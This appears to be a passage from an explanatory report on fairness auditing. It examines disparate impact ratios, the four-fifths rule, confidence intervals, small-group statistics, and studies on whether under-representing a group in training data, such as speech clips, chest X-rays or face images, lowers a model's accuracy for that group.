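The opposite happened with *knowledge distillation*, in which the small detector learns to imitate a much larger speech model. López and colleagues report that distillation widened the accent gap by 20.13%, which is exactly the result if the detector misses one fewer central southern clip and the same three northern clips. The fairness measure worsened because detection improved for central southern speakers, although northern speakers were no worse off. The same study reports that distillation reduced the gap between men and women by 67.35%, which is the result of detecting one more clip from a woman.

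Another method, which imitates the sound of different microphones, has the same two percentages, 67.35 and −20.13. Such coincidences are likely when only a handful of clips can change. A third method, FilterAugment, randomly strengthens or weakens frequency bands. Its published percentages are consistent with a total of 12 missed phrases, four fewer than with frequency masking, but López and colleagues ranked it lower because it widened the accent gap. Someone choosing a detector for actual users might reasonably prefer it because it misses fewer phrases.

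### The claimed reductions

The study's headline result is that frequency masking reduced the gaps by 39.94% for sex, 83.65% for age and 40.48% for accent. López and colleagues repeat these figures in the abstract of the published workshop paper. The first agrees with the gaps they print, but the other two do not:

| Attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction from the printed gaps | Claimed reduction |
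|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0038 | 0.0023 | 39% | 39.94% |
| Age | 0.0129 | 0.0052 | 60% | 83.65% |
| Accent | 0.0092 | 0.0089 | 3% | 40.48% |

The difference for sex is only rounding. For accent, the printed gaps and the claimed reduction probably compare different groups. The study defines the gap as the largest difference between any two groups, and the printed gaps follow that definition. The claimed reduction seems to follow only central southern and northern speakers, the two groups furthest apart at the start. Their difference fell from 0.0092 to 0.0054, a reduction of 40.48% when calculated from whole clips. But after masking, non-native speakers had the highest score, 0.0089 above northern speakers, so the largest gap had barely changed.

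The age figure seems to combine the same change with a misprint. The study reports a score of 0.9880 for the 21–30 group after masking, which is impossible with 115 clips. Two misses would give 0.9912 and three would give 0.9868. With 0.9868, the difference between the 21–30 and 41–50 groups is 0.0021, exactly 83.65% less than before. But the 31–40 group had the lowest score after masking, 0.9828, so the largest gap would be 0.0040, a reduction of 69%.

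On this reading, most of the improvement for age came from the detector doing worse for people in their twenties, missing three of their clips instead of one. It also detected one more clip from people in their forties.

### Why the link remains open

The study trained every version of the detector on the same OK Aura clips, so the age result can't show whether representation matters. To find out whether having fewer women in the data makes the detector worse for women, researchers would have to train it several times on sets of the same size with different shares of women, and compare the results on many speakers.

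Without that, other differences between the groups could hide an effect or imitate one. The clips were recorded in quiet and noisy rooms and on many devices, and López and colleagues looked at sex, age and accent one at a time. If the volunteers in their twenties happened to record in quieter rooms, they could have had the best score despite having fewer clips. If the northern speakers happened to be older, an apparent effect of accent could really be an effect of age.

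The exclusions also removed the groups most likely to suffer from a shortage of data. Two thousand clips of women may be enough for learning a single short phrase, so a ratio of 0.717 may do no harm here even if scarcity matters elsewhere. Any harm would be easier to find among teenagers and people over 50, because the detector had few examples from them, but the study has no scores for these groups.

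## Thresholds, small samples and the choice of outcome

The OK Aura ratio for sex is 0.717, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but that threshold has no mathematical basis. The only special value of a ratio is 1, where the two rates are equal, and the disparity grows smoothly as the ratio falls. Selection rates of 39.9% and 50% give a ratio just under 0.8, and rates of 40.1% and 50% give one just over it, although the difference is two people in a thousand. Someone auditing a dataset can therefore choose a different threshold, depending on how much harm a shortage would do, or report the ratio without one.

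### Ratios above and below 1

If women's rate is 0.8 times men's, men's rate is 1.25 times women's. Both numbers describe the same data, but 0.8 is 0.2 below parity and 1.25 is 0.25 above it. The mismatch grows with the disparity, so a ratio of 0.1 becomes 10 when the groups are swapped. An auditor who accepted anything from 0.8 to 1.2 would pass a ratio of 0.82 but fail its reciprocal, 1.22.

Averaging ratios is misleading for the same reason. Suppose the ratio of women's to men's rates is 0.5 in one city and 2 in another. The average is 1.25, which suggests that women have the higher rate overall, but dividing men's rates by women's also gives an average of 1.25, which suggests that men have the higher rate.

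Taking the logarithm of the ratio fixes this, because the logarithm of 1/*r* is minus the logarithm of *r*. Qi and colleagues did this for clinical trials. The natural logarithm is −0.223 for 0.8, 0 for parity and +0.223 for 1.25. The two cities' ratios have logarithms of −0.693 and +0.693, which average to 0. Few readers think in logarithms, so analysts usually calculate on the log scale and convert the answer back to a ratio.

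The threshold also means something different when it is applied to the difference between the rates instead of their ratio. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. The two limits are equivalent only when the higher rate is 100%. Rates of 10% and 30% differ by 0.2, which is within the limit on the difference, but their ratio is 0.33, which is below 0.8.

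### Two firms with the same ratio

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The larger firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the smaller has 10. Both have a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. But if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

A *confidence interval* shows how fragile the ratio is by giving the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the result. It treats a firm's decisions as a sample of what the same hiring process would do with many more applicants of the same kind. The calculation starts from one group's observed selection rate, *p* = *x*/*n*, where *n* is the number of applicants in the group and *x* is the number selected.

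1. If the decisions are independent, the variance of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.
2. A small change in *p* changes its logarithm by about that change divided by *p*. The variance of the logarithm is therefore about (1 − *p*)/(*np*), which equals 1/*x* − 1/*n*.
3. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between two such logarithms, and the variances of independent groups add up.

With *d* for women and *a* for men, the standard error of the log ratio is

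√(1/x_d − 1/n_d + 1/x_a − 1/n_a).

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log ratio. For the larger firm, the standard error is √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/30 − 1/100), or 0.25. The log ratio is −0.405, so the interval runs from −0.90 to 0.09, or from 0.41 to 1.09 as a ratio.

| | Women hired | Men hired | Ratio | Standard error (log) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
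| Larger firm | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| Smaller firm | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.14 to 3.2 |

Raghavan and Kim rightly call the disparity more meaningful at the larger firm, but neither firm's interval excludes parity (a ratio of 1) or 0.8. At these hiring rates, a firm would need about 150 applicants of each sex for the interval to exclude 1, and about 730 for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

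Calculating the interval on the plain ratio instead of its logarithm would give the smaller firm a range from −0.37 to 1.71, but a ratio can't be negative. With large samples the choice makes little difference. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, calculated an interval directly on the ratio of 0.36 between women and men in the large income dataset that Zafar and colleagues also used, and got 0.34 to 0.38. They observe that most researchers who use the measure report only the ratio, without estimating its reliability.

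When samples are small, a fixed threshold can flag a difference that is due to chance and miss one that is real. Suppose a firm gives every applicant a 30% chance of being hired. With 10 applicants of each sex, the lower hiring rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about three quarters of the time, and with 100 of each, about 30% of the time. If women's true chance is 20% and men's is still 30%, the firm with 100 of each will pass nearly a quarter of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* warned of both errors in 1979, the year after the federal agencies adopted the rule.

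Borderline results also change easily for other reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same trained models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, and checked whether the gap between groups stayed within a limit of 0.05. Of the 17 results whose interval included the limit, 6 switched between pass and fail, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it switched.

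Raghavan and Kim explain that a test for statistical significance, used instead of a threshold, will detect differences too small to deserve legal action if it has enough data. If an employer selected 49% of 100,000 women and 50% of 100,000 men, the ratio would be 0.98 and its confidence interval about 0.97 to 0.99, which excludes parity. Together, the ratio and interval show that the disparity is real but small.

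The formula fails if a firm hires nobody from one group, because 1/*x* is then infinite, and it is rough when *x* is only 2 or 3. Bayesian methods work better with small numbers. They start from a *prior*, which describes which selection rates are plausible before anyone sees the data, and then use the data to update it. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) applies these methods to court cases and compares neutral priors with ones that favor the plaintiff or the defendant. If all rates are equally plausible under the prior, the probability that women's underlying chance of being hired is lower than men's is about 95% at the larger firm and 68% at the smaller.

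With equal numbers of applicants and that neutral prior, any shortfall gives a probability above 50%, so 68% may not be enough even though US civil courts generally decide on the balance of probabilities. The probability that the ratio is low enough to matter is more useful, but with ten applicants of each sex it depends heavily on the prior.

### Selectivity

For the same difference in selection rates, the ratio is lower when a selection process is strict than when it is lenient. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 1.5% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants with one that hires 73% and 90%. The strict employer fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, and the lenient one passes with 0.81. Yet the disparity means 5 fewer hires per 1,000 Black applicants at the strict employer and 170 fewer at the lenient one.

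A threshold of 0.8 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, which is 18 percentage points when that rate is 90% and 0.4 points when it is 2%. A process that accepts at least 80% of every group always passes.

Strict selection also makes the ratio harder to estimate, because the standard error depends mainly on the number selected. The lenient employer would need just over 40 applicants in each group for the interval to exclude parity, while the strict employer would need about 5,300. By contrast, Raghavan and Kim point out that a difference of five percentage points between two rates is easier to detect when the rates are near 0% or 100% than when they are near 50%.

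Many hiring programs give each applicant a score, and the employer decides how high a score is enough. The ratio then depends on that cut-off. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the average for group B is half a standard deviation lower than for group A:

| A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Ratio of pass rates (B to A) | Ratio of failure rates (B to A) |
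|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 | 2.17 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 1.07 |

The program and the applicants are the same in every row. An employer who wants to pass the four-fifths rule can lower the cut-off, but B's lower scores will still affect who is chosen if managers later select from the top of the ranking down.

### Counting successes or failures

The last two columns of the table show that as the cut-off rises, the pass rates become more unequal and the failure rates less unequal. Swapping the groups only inverts the ratio, but switching the outcome from passing to failing gives a different ratio, which can't be calculated from the first without the rates.

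If 96% of one group and 99% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, which is close to parity. But the failure rates are 4% and 1%, so the first group fails four times as often. The arrest-record example in the 1979 guidance and the hair test in *Jones v. City of Boston* both had this pattern.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, recounts how Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, addressed it in her 1958 article "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" She proposed counting the people a treatment can act on. A vaccine acts on those who would otherwise fall ill, so its benefit is the percentage reduction in illness. Smoking acts on those who would otherwise survive, so its harm is the percentage reduction in survivors. If smoking never saves anyone, that percentage is the share of would-be survivors it kills, whereas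 the percentage increase in deaths is not a share of any group of people.

In the test example, this reasoning favors comparing pass rates. Suppose the group with the 96% pass rate would have matched the other group's 99% without an unfair barrier, and that the barrier helped nobody pass. The barrier then turned away about 3% of the people who would otherwise have passed. But Sheps wanted to measure the effect of a treatment, while an auditor may want to know how failures are distributed between the groups. If failing means losing a job, a group that fails four times as often has a serious complaint even though most of its members pass. The simplest safeguard is to publish both groups' rates, so readers can calculate either ratio.

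The same choice arises with labels. In the OK Aura test set, the label-rate ratio of northern to central southern speakers is probably about 0.88. For clips without the phrase, the ratio is 2.0, because they make up 22% of the northern clips and 11% of the central southern ones. Which ratio matters depends on the developer's purpose, and for a study of false alarms it is the one for clips without the phrase.

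When the outcome is unfavorable, a ratio above 1 is the warning sign. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested models that predict which borrowers will default, using data from the lender Lending Club. One model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as the richest quarter, although the poorest had defaulted only 1.44 times as often. Software that warns only about ratios below 0.8 would pass this model. An auditor who compared the shares of borrowers not flagged would also pass it, because the model flagged under 4% of every income group, which makes that ratio at least 0.96.

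Narla then applied a common correction, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, and the ratio fell from 2.78 to 0.97. It was near parity because the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual default rate of 20%. Poor borrowers were therefore much more likely to be flagged than before. Narla acknowledges that part of this increase may have come from a simultaneous change in how the program chose its cut-offs, but the increase would not be visible in the ratio of 0.97 whatever its cause.

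### Exact counts and uncertain inferences

A headcount ratio describes the dataset with no margin of error, as does a label-rate ratio for the labels in the file. Sampling error arises only when an auditor uses the data to infer something about a wider source, such as whether Telefónica's way of finding volunteers tends to attract more men than women. Besse and colleagues calculated their interval for this purpose, using records from 1994 to represent the US population. The interval does not account for changes since 1994 or for faults in how the records were collected.

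An inclusion ratio can be uncertain even if the dataset's count is exact, because the reference population is often estimated, as it was for the ACCORD diabetes trial.

For a headcount ratio there is no list of candidates, so the standard error of the logarithm is √(1/n_d + 1/n_a), where n_d and n_a are the two counts. The result depends heavily on what the auditor counts, as the OK Aura test set illustrates:

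| Unit | Women | Men | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 254 | 321 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| Speakers | 20 | 27 | 0.74 | 0.42 to 1.32 |

The interval for clips excludes parity only because the formula counts each clip as a separate volunteer. Telefónica recruited people, so the interval for speakers is the relevant one. Even if the test speakers were randomly selected from the volunteers, 47 people would be too few to show that recruitment favored men.

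Repeated recordings of the same speaker add less information the more similar they are. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent clips is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of clips, *m* is the number per speaker and ρ is the correlation between clips from the same speaker. The 20 women have 254 clips, or about 12.7 each. The effective number is 254 if each woman's clips are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), about 37 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if her clips are all alike in the relevant respect (ρ = 1).

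Minimum group sizes can fail when the same person is counted more than once. *Same Model, Different People* required at least 30 positive cases before comparing groups' error rates. In its hospital data on diabetes, two racial groups met this minimum with 43 and 31 cases of readmission, but these came from 38 and 24 patients. A minimum of 30 patients would have excluded the smaller group.

### The worst pair among many groups

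López and colleagues report the most unequal pair of groups. When groups are compared by headcount, that pair is the largest and the smallest. When they are compared by rates estimated from samples, reporting the most unequal pair exaggerates the disparity, because chance has probably raised the highest observed rate and reduced the lowest.

Suppose every group has 100 people and the same true selection rate of 30%. With two groups, the lower observed rate will typically be about 84% of the higher. With ten groups, the lowest will typically be about 62% of the highest, well below the four-fifths threshold, although nobody has treated any group differently. For the typical ratio to reach 80%, each group needs about 60 people when there are two groups and about 450 when there are ten.

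In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they tested, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age only because the data have 40 languages and 15 age bands.

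One recommended method measures the spread of the groups' rates by their variance and subtracts the part that sampling noise alone would produce. *Bootstrapping*, a common way to estimate an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, adds more noise and so needs a further correction. When 100 simulated groups had identical true rates, none of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, but over 99% of the fully corrected ones did. On the income dataset, the uncorrected method indicated clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners a model identified, but the corrected intervals included zero.

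A very small group can determine the result. Narla's test data for COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one of those two groups had the highest or lowest value in every comparison. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between groups was 1.000, the maximum possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296.

Leaving out small groups makes the figures steadier, but Lum and colleagues warn that it may further marginalize people already at a disadvantage. Merging small groups can hide differences between them. If 30% of group A, 10% of group B and 50% of group C have the positive label, and B and C are the same size, then B and C combined have a rate of 30%, the same as group A, and the ratio is 1. An auditor should therefore choose the groups before looking at the rates, and can list a very small group with its headcount but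 no estimated rate.

### Combinations of attributes

In its 1979 guidance, the EEOC gave a reason for not requiring comparisons of subgroups such as Black women. It considered a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though it added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. Unlikely is not impossible, as these made-up hiring rates show, with 100 applicants in each cell:

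| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Women | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The ratios for sex and for race are both 1, but the employer hires Black women at 0.6 times the rate of white women or Black men.

López and colleagues acknowledge that examining one attribute at a time could miss a problem for older women with regional accents. But their categories of sex, age and accent make 150 combinations, and the whole collection has 546 speakers, an average of fewer than four per combination. The test set has 47 speakers, so at least 103 combinations have none. Small groups also occur in larger datasets. Lum and colleagues found fewer than 50 people in some combinations of race and sex in the income dataset, and just one person in many combinations of race and ten-year age band.

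One proposed remedy multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the population, so that a tiny group can't dominate the result. This can hide serious harm. For example, a 50-percentage-point gap for 1% of the population scores 0.005, half the score of a 2-point gap for 50% of the population.

Ferrara and colleagues instead use a significance test that adapts to the size of the group, with a Bayesian version for small groups. They also calculate how small a group can be before the test can no longer detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because even 34 rejections out of 34 could too easily happen by chance. The test will always find "no significant disparity" for a smaller group, however the model treats its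 members.

Headcounts do not have this limit. An auditor can count the older women with a northern accent in a speech dataset and, if there are none, report that without a significance test.

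## Whether under-representation makes a model less accurate for a group

People who treat a low ratio as the sign of an unfair model usually rely, openly or not, on an argument with three premises:

1. A low ratio means that a group has too little data.
2. Too little data raises the model's error for that group.
3. A higher error harms the group.

A low ratio in the data is not a reliable sign of an unfair model. Leaving all or nearly all of a group out of the training data often makes a model less accurate for that group. Moderate imbalances have much less predictable effects, and many performance gaps have nothing to do with how many records each group has.

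### A low ratio and too little data

Suppose one speech dataset has 200 clips of women and 800 of men, and another has 20,000 clips of women and 80,000 of men. The headcount ratio is 0.25 in both. But if 800 clips are enough for a model to learn men's voices, 20,000 clips from a similar variety of speakers are probably enough for it to learn women's.

A group has too little data when adding more would noticeably reduce the model's error for that group. The amount a group needs depends largely on how difficult the task is, which the disparate impact ratio does not measure.

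Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of its make-up. They start from the performance gap between two groups and define two quantities:

- *Sample size bias* is the gap for a model trained on *m* records, minus the gap the same method would produce with unlimited data. Since nobody has unlimited data, they use the largest training set available instead.
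- *Underrepresentation bias* is the gap for a model trained on a given mix of the groups, minus the gap for a model trained on the same number of records in the population's proportions.

Underrepresentation bias is therefore zero by definition when the inclusion ratio is 1. Sample size bias can be large at any ratio.

Zhioua and colleagues measured sample size bias and underrepresentation bias by drawing 30 random samples for each size or mix, training a model on each, and averaging the results. They used standard datasets, including the income data that Zafar and colleagues had used. Sample size bias was large for small training sets and shrank as the sets grew. In training sets of 1,000 records, underrepresentation bias grew as the mix moved away from the population's. It was largest at the extremes, where one group made up less than 2% of the records, or fewer than 20 people. This is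 a far more severe shortage than the four-fifths threshold was meant to detect. The gaps in false positive and true positive rates changed more than the gap in overall error, which stayed fairly stable even at these extremes.

In one version of the income data, Zhioua and colleagues gave the positive label to 90% of men and 10% of women. Surprisingly, models trained on small samples of these data had smaller gaps between men and women than models trained on large ones, by as much as 0.38. The models trained on few records had hardly learned to use sex as a predictor, while those trained on more had learned the pattern thoroughly. Extreme mixes of the groups also narrowed the gap in these very unequal data, but widened it in data where both groups had similar label rates.

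Zhioua and colleagues describe this as small datasets "underestimating" discrimination. The word is a little misleading, because they tested the models on large test sets, so the models trained on few records really did treat men and women more alike. Such a model underestimates discrimination only if somebody uses it to predict how a model trained on more data would behave. An auditor can't tell from a low ratio whether the shortage will widen a gap or narrow it.

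### How a group's error falls with data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for the relationship between a group's data and its error. With simplified symbols, it is

error for group *g* ≈ *a*/(n_g)^*p* + *b*/*n*^*q* + *c*,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and *n* is the number from everyone. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whoever the records come from. The last term, *c*, is a floor that more data of the same kind will not remove. All the constants can differ between groups.

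The formula shows why size matters so much. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *p* and *q* are both 1/2 (so the terms shrink with the square root of the number of records), and the floor is 2% for both sexes:

| Training data | Ratio | Women's error | Men's error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 women, 800 men | 0.25 | 12.2% | 8.7% | 3.5 |
| 500 women, 500 men | 1.00 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0 |
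| 20,000 women, 80,000 men | 0.25 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.35 |

Women do far better with the large, unbalanced dataset than with the small, balanced one. Now suppose their recordings are noisier, so their error cannot fall below 5% however many more of these recordings are added. The gap in the balanced dataset is then 3 points.

If a developer trains a separate model for each group, *b* is zero and only the group's own records help. If the groups don't differ in any way that matters for the task, *a* is zero, and a model can learn everything it needs about women from recordings of men. Most tasks lie between these extremes. Rolf and colleagues, for example, describe a simple model in which two groups share every parameter except a starting value. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared parameters, but only a group's own data help to estimate its starting value.

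They fitted the formula to five datasets and found tasks near both limits. In one task, a program had to decide whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. The fitted exponent implies that ten times as many animal pictures would cut the first term of the error for animals by about 66%. For women in the income dataset, ten times as many records would cut it by only about 4%. Learning how jobs and schooling relate to income apparently carries over between the sexes much better than learning to tell birds from horses carries over to telling planes from cars.

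The fit captures the general shape of the curves but is too unstable for precise planning. Rolf and colleagues used it to decide how many reviews of history and fantasy books to collect, based on a pilot sample of 2,500 of each. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot.

The formula also gives the mix of groups that minimizes the average error over the population. If all groups are equally hard to learn and *p* is 1, each group's share of the data should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group with 10% of the population should supply 25% of the records (since √0.1 is a third of √0.9). Its headcount ratio would be 0.33, which looks like a severe shortage, but its inclusion ratio would be 3, which looks like a large excess. The assumptions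 are strict, and the fitted exponents often differed between groups, but the result is still a reason not to treat either equal numbers or the population's proportions as the ideal for accuracy.

### Pretrained models

Many developers now start with a large model that somebody else has trained on a broad collection of data and *fine-tune* it, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Under-representing a group in the smaller dataset might then matter less, because the model has already learned a good deal about the group.

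In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether under-representation makes a model less accurate for a group. They varied the group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total amount of data fixed. They repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments into groups, with nine runs for each setting.

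The results varied widely. A model for finding fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. Alloula and colleagues then checked whether extra data helped most for groups that were scarce in the original training data, groups on which the original model performed badly, or groups with an uneven mix of positive and negative labels. None of these three common explanations predicted the results consistently. For example, patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays made up less than 20% of the original data, but increasing their share did not improve the model's performance on them.

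Alloula and colleagues base their own explanation on the numbers that a neural network computes from each image before its last layer classifies it. If these numbers are similar for healthy men and healthy women, and for ill men and ill women, a last layer trained on men should work for women too. They measure the difference between two groups by the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the numbers have the same distribution in both groups and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for each label, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy.

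The proof supports the idea, but the limit it gives is loose in practice. In a test of telling odd from even handwritten digits, colored red or green, the distance between the colors was about 0.08, close to that for a random split. The theorem would allow accuracy to change by about 16 percentage points, but the share of each color made almost no difference. Stronger evidence comes from comparing many groupings, where the further apart two groups were in the model's internal representations, the more their accuracy depended on their share of the data. This also held when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, with effects up to ten times as large.

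In fine-tuning experiments with two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each already trained on more than a million images, balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect. Balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points.

Demographic balance may still matter for pretrained models despite these results. Alloula and colleagues used coarse groups, such as white and non-white patients, which could hide a difference between two smaller ethnic groups. A pretrained model may also have already learned from plenty of data on both sexes, even if one sex was scarce in the fine-tuning data.

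The evidence from language models is less direct. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores how well these models represent the people of different countries, using survey questions on subjects such as happiness. Fine-tuning a model for German culture improved its score for groups within Germany in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and the average score fell slightly. Fine-tuning for Mexican culture also helped in 18 of 48 comparisons within Mexico. These results suggest that training a model on more material about a group does not guarantee that it will represent the group better. The source of the data can still change a model's behavior. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), models fine-tuned on women's feedback produced less toxic text than models fine-tuned on men's, though this difference reflects whose preferences the models follow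 rather than how accurate they are for women or men.

### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

The best-known experiment in favor of balanced data comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained networks to recognize 14 chest diseases, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The total number of images stayed the same, and so did the number of cases of each disease in the male and female sets. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits of the data and tested every model on men and women separately.

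The study measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex across all diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data. The result held for three network designs and a second dataset.

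A quarter of the images corresponds to a headcount ratio of 0.33, but in a collection of this size it is still thousands of X-rays. A large dataset therefore does not always prevent a low ratio from reducing accuracy. Raising a sex's share from a quarter to a half improved the model's performance for that sex, but Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference for either sex between a balanced dataset and one drawn entirely from that sex. This is what one would expect from the formula of Rolf and colleagues if a group's own data have diminishing returns and the other group's data are also useful.

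Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, but chose the images differently. Some patients in these collections have more than a hundred X-rays, so a few people can dominate the training data. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, trained models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested them all on equal numbers of men and women.

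They confirmed that the share of women in the training images affects performance, strongly for some diseases. But if imbalance were the only cause of the gaps, the model would always perform better for the sex with more training images, and in most cases it did not. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the model performed better for men in one dataset at every share of women, even when it was trained only on images of women. In the other dataset, it performed better for women at every share. Because the same disease and ratios produced opposite gaps, something about the datasets themselves must have contributed.

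Weng and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on the other. A large gap between groups for pneumothorax appeared only when the test images came from one of the two datasets, regardless of which one the model was trained on. The make-up of the training data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

### Face recognition and the limits of balance

Face recognition programs are usually more accurate for men than for women, and their training data usually contains more men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, quotes the common assumption that systems built on skewed data are "bound to produce biased models". If that assumption is right, training on equal numbers of men and women should remove most of the gap in accuracy.

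Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 models, one for each combination of two face datasets, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. Models trained on balanced data were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Five of the seven mixes had the same total number of people and images, so they isolate the effect of the ratio. These are the results for the better collection and the best training method, tested on photographs of white people. The figures are the percentage of matching pairs that the program recognized, with the threshold set so that it wrongly matched one pair of different people in 100,000:

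| Women's share of training data | Men | Women | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 |

Accuracy for women rises at every step, so their share does matter here. But most of the improvement comes early, and men still lead when there are three women in the data for every man. With this collection and training method, the gap was smallest at 75% women in all four test sets. (The paper's abstract instead puts the smallest gap at a mix with more men, which its own results for the best model contradict.)

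The other combinations were less consistent. Accuracy for men was highest with all-male training data in 20 of 24 cases, but accuracy for women was highest with all-female data in only 6 of 24. Adding some men to the training data often improved the results for women.

A developer who has already collected the data may try to balance them by discarding some. Albiero and colleagues compared the full collection, which had about twice as many images of men as of women, with a version that dropped enough men to make the numbers equal. This raised the headcount ratio from 0.51 to 1, but with the best training method it lowered women's accuracy in three of the four test sets. In the hardest set, made up of celebrity images and videos from the web, women's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 22.3% and men's from 52.4% to 40.0%. The gap shrank because men's accuracy fell more. With the simplest training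 method, dropping men improved accuracy for both sexes in every test, so the effect of balancing depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Other causes of a gap

A model may be less accurate for a group because that group's cases are harder. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast tissue, which casts a shadow over the lower lungs in an X-ray and can confuse both radiologists and software. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this would be a higher error floor for women. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied a group's share in steps of 5% on three datasets about law students, income and crime. Some gaps persisted at every share, and the paper attributes them largely to the difficulty of learning.

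It is hard to establish that a model is less accurate for a group because that group's cases are more difficult. Weng and colleagues tested the breast-shadow theory by cutting off the lower two fifths of every X-ray, which left only the part above the breasts. The models became slightly less accurate for both sexes, but the gap remained. A difference in anatomy should also produce a similar gap in every dataset, but the pneumothorax gap differed between datasets.

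Poor labels are another possible cause. Software produced the disease labels in these collections from radiologists' reports, and earlier researchers had noticed that it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding", which labels a patient with a known disease as healthy. Such mistakes would be most common among people with many scans. If one sex includes more of these people, its labels will be worse, and a model may score badly on that sex even when its answers are right. Recording quality can also differ between groups. Collecting more data by the same method would not fix either problem.

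The same feature can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose a hiring program uses gaps in employment to predict performance. In the training data, a gap often follows a dismissal for men, but for women it usually follows the birth of a child and does not predict performance. A model that applies one rule to everybody will mostly learn the pattern of the larger group. Training on equal numbers of men and women would produce a compromise between the two patterns, which may fit neither group well. The better remedy is a more informative feature, such as the reason for the gap. Rolf and colleagues note more generally that an apparent need for much more data from a group may be a need for a better model or better features.

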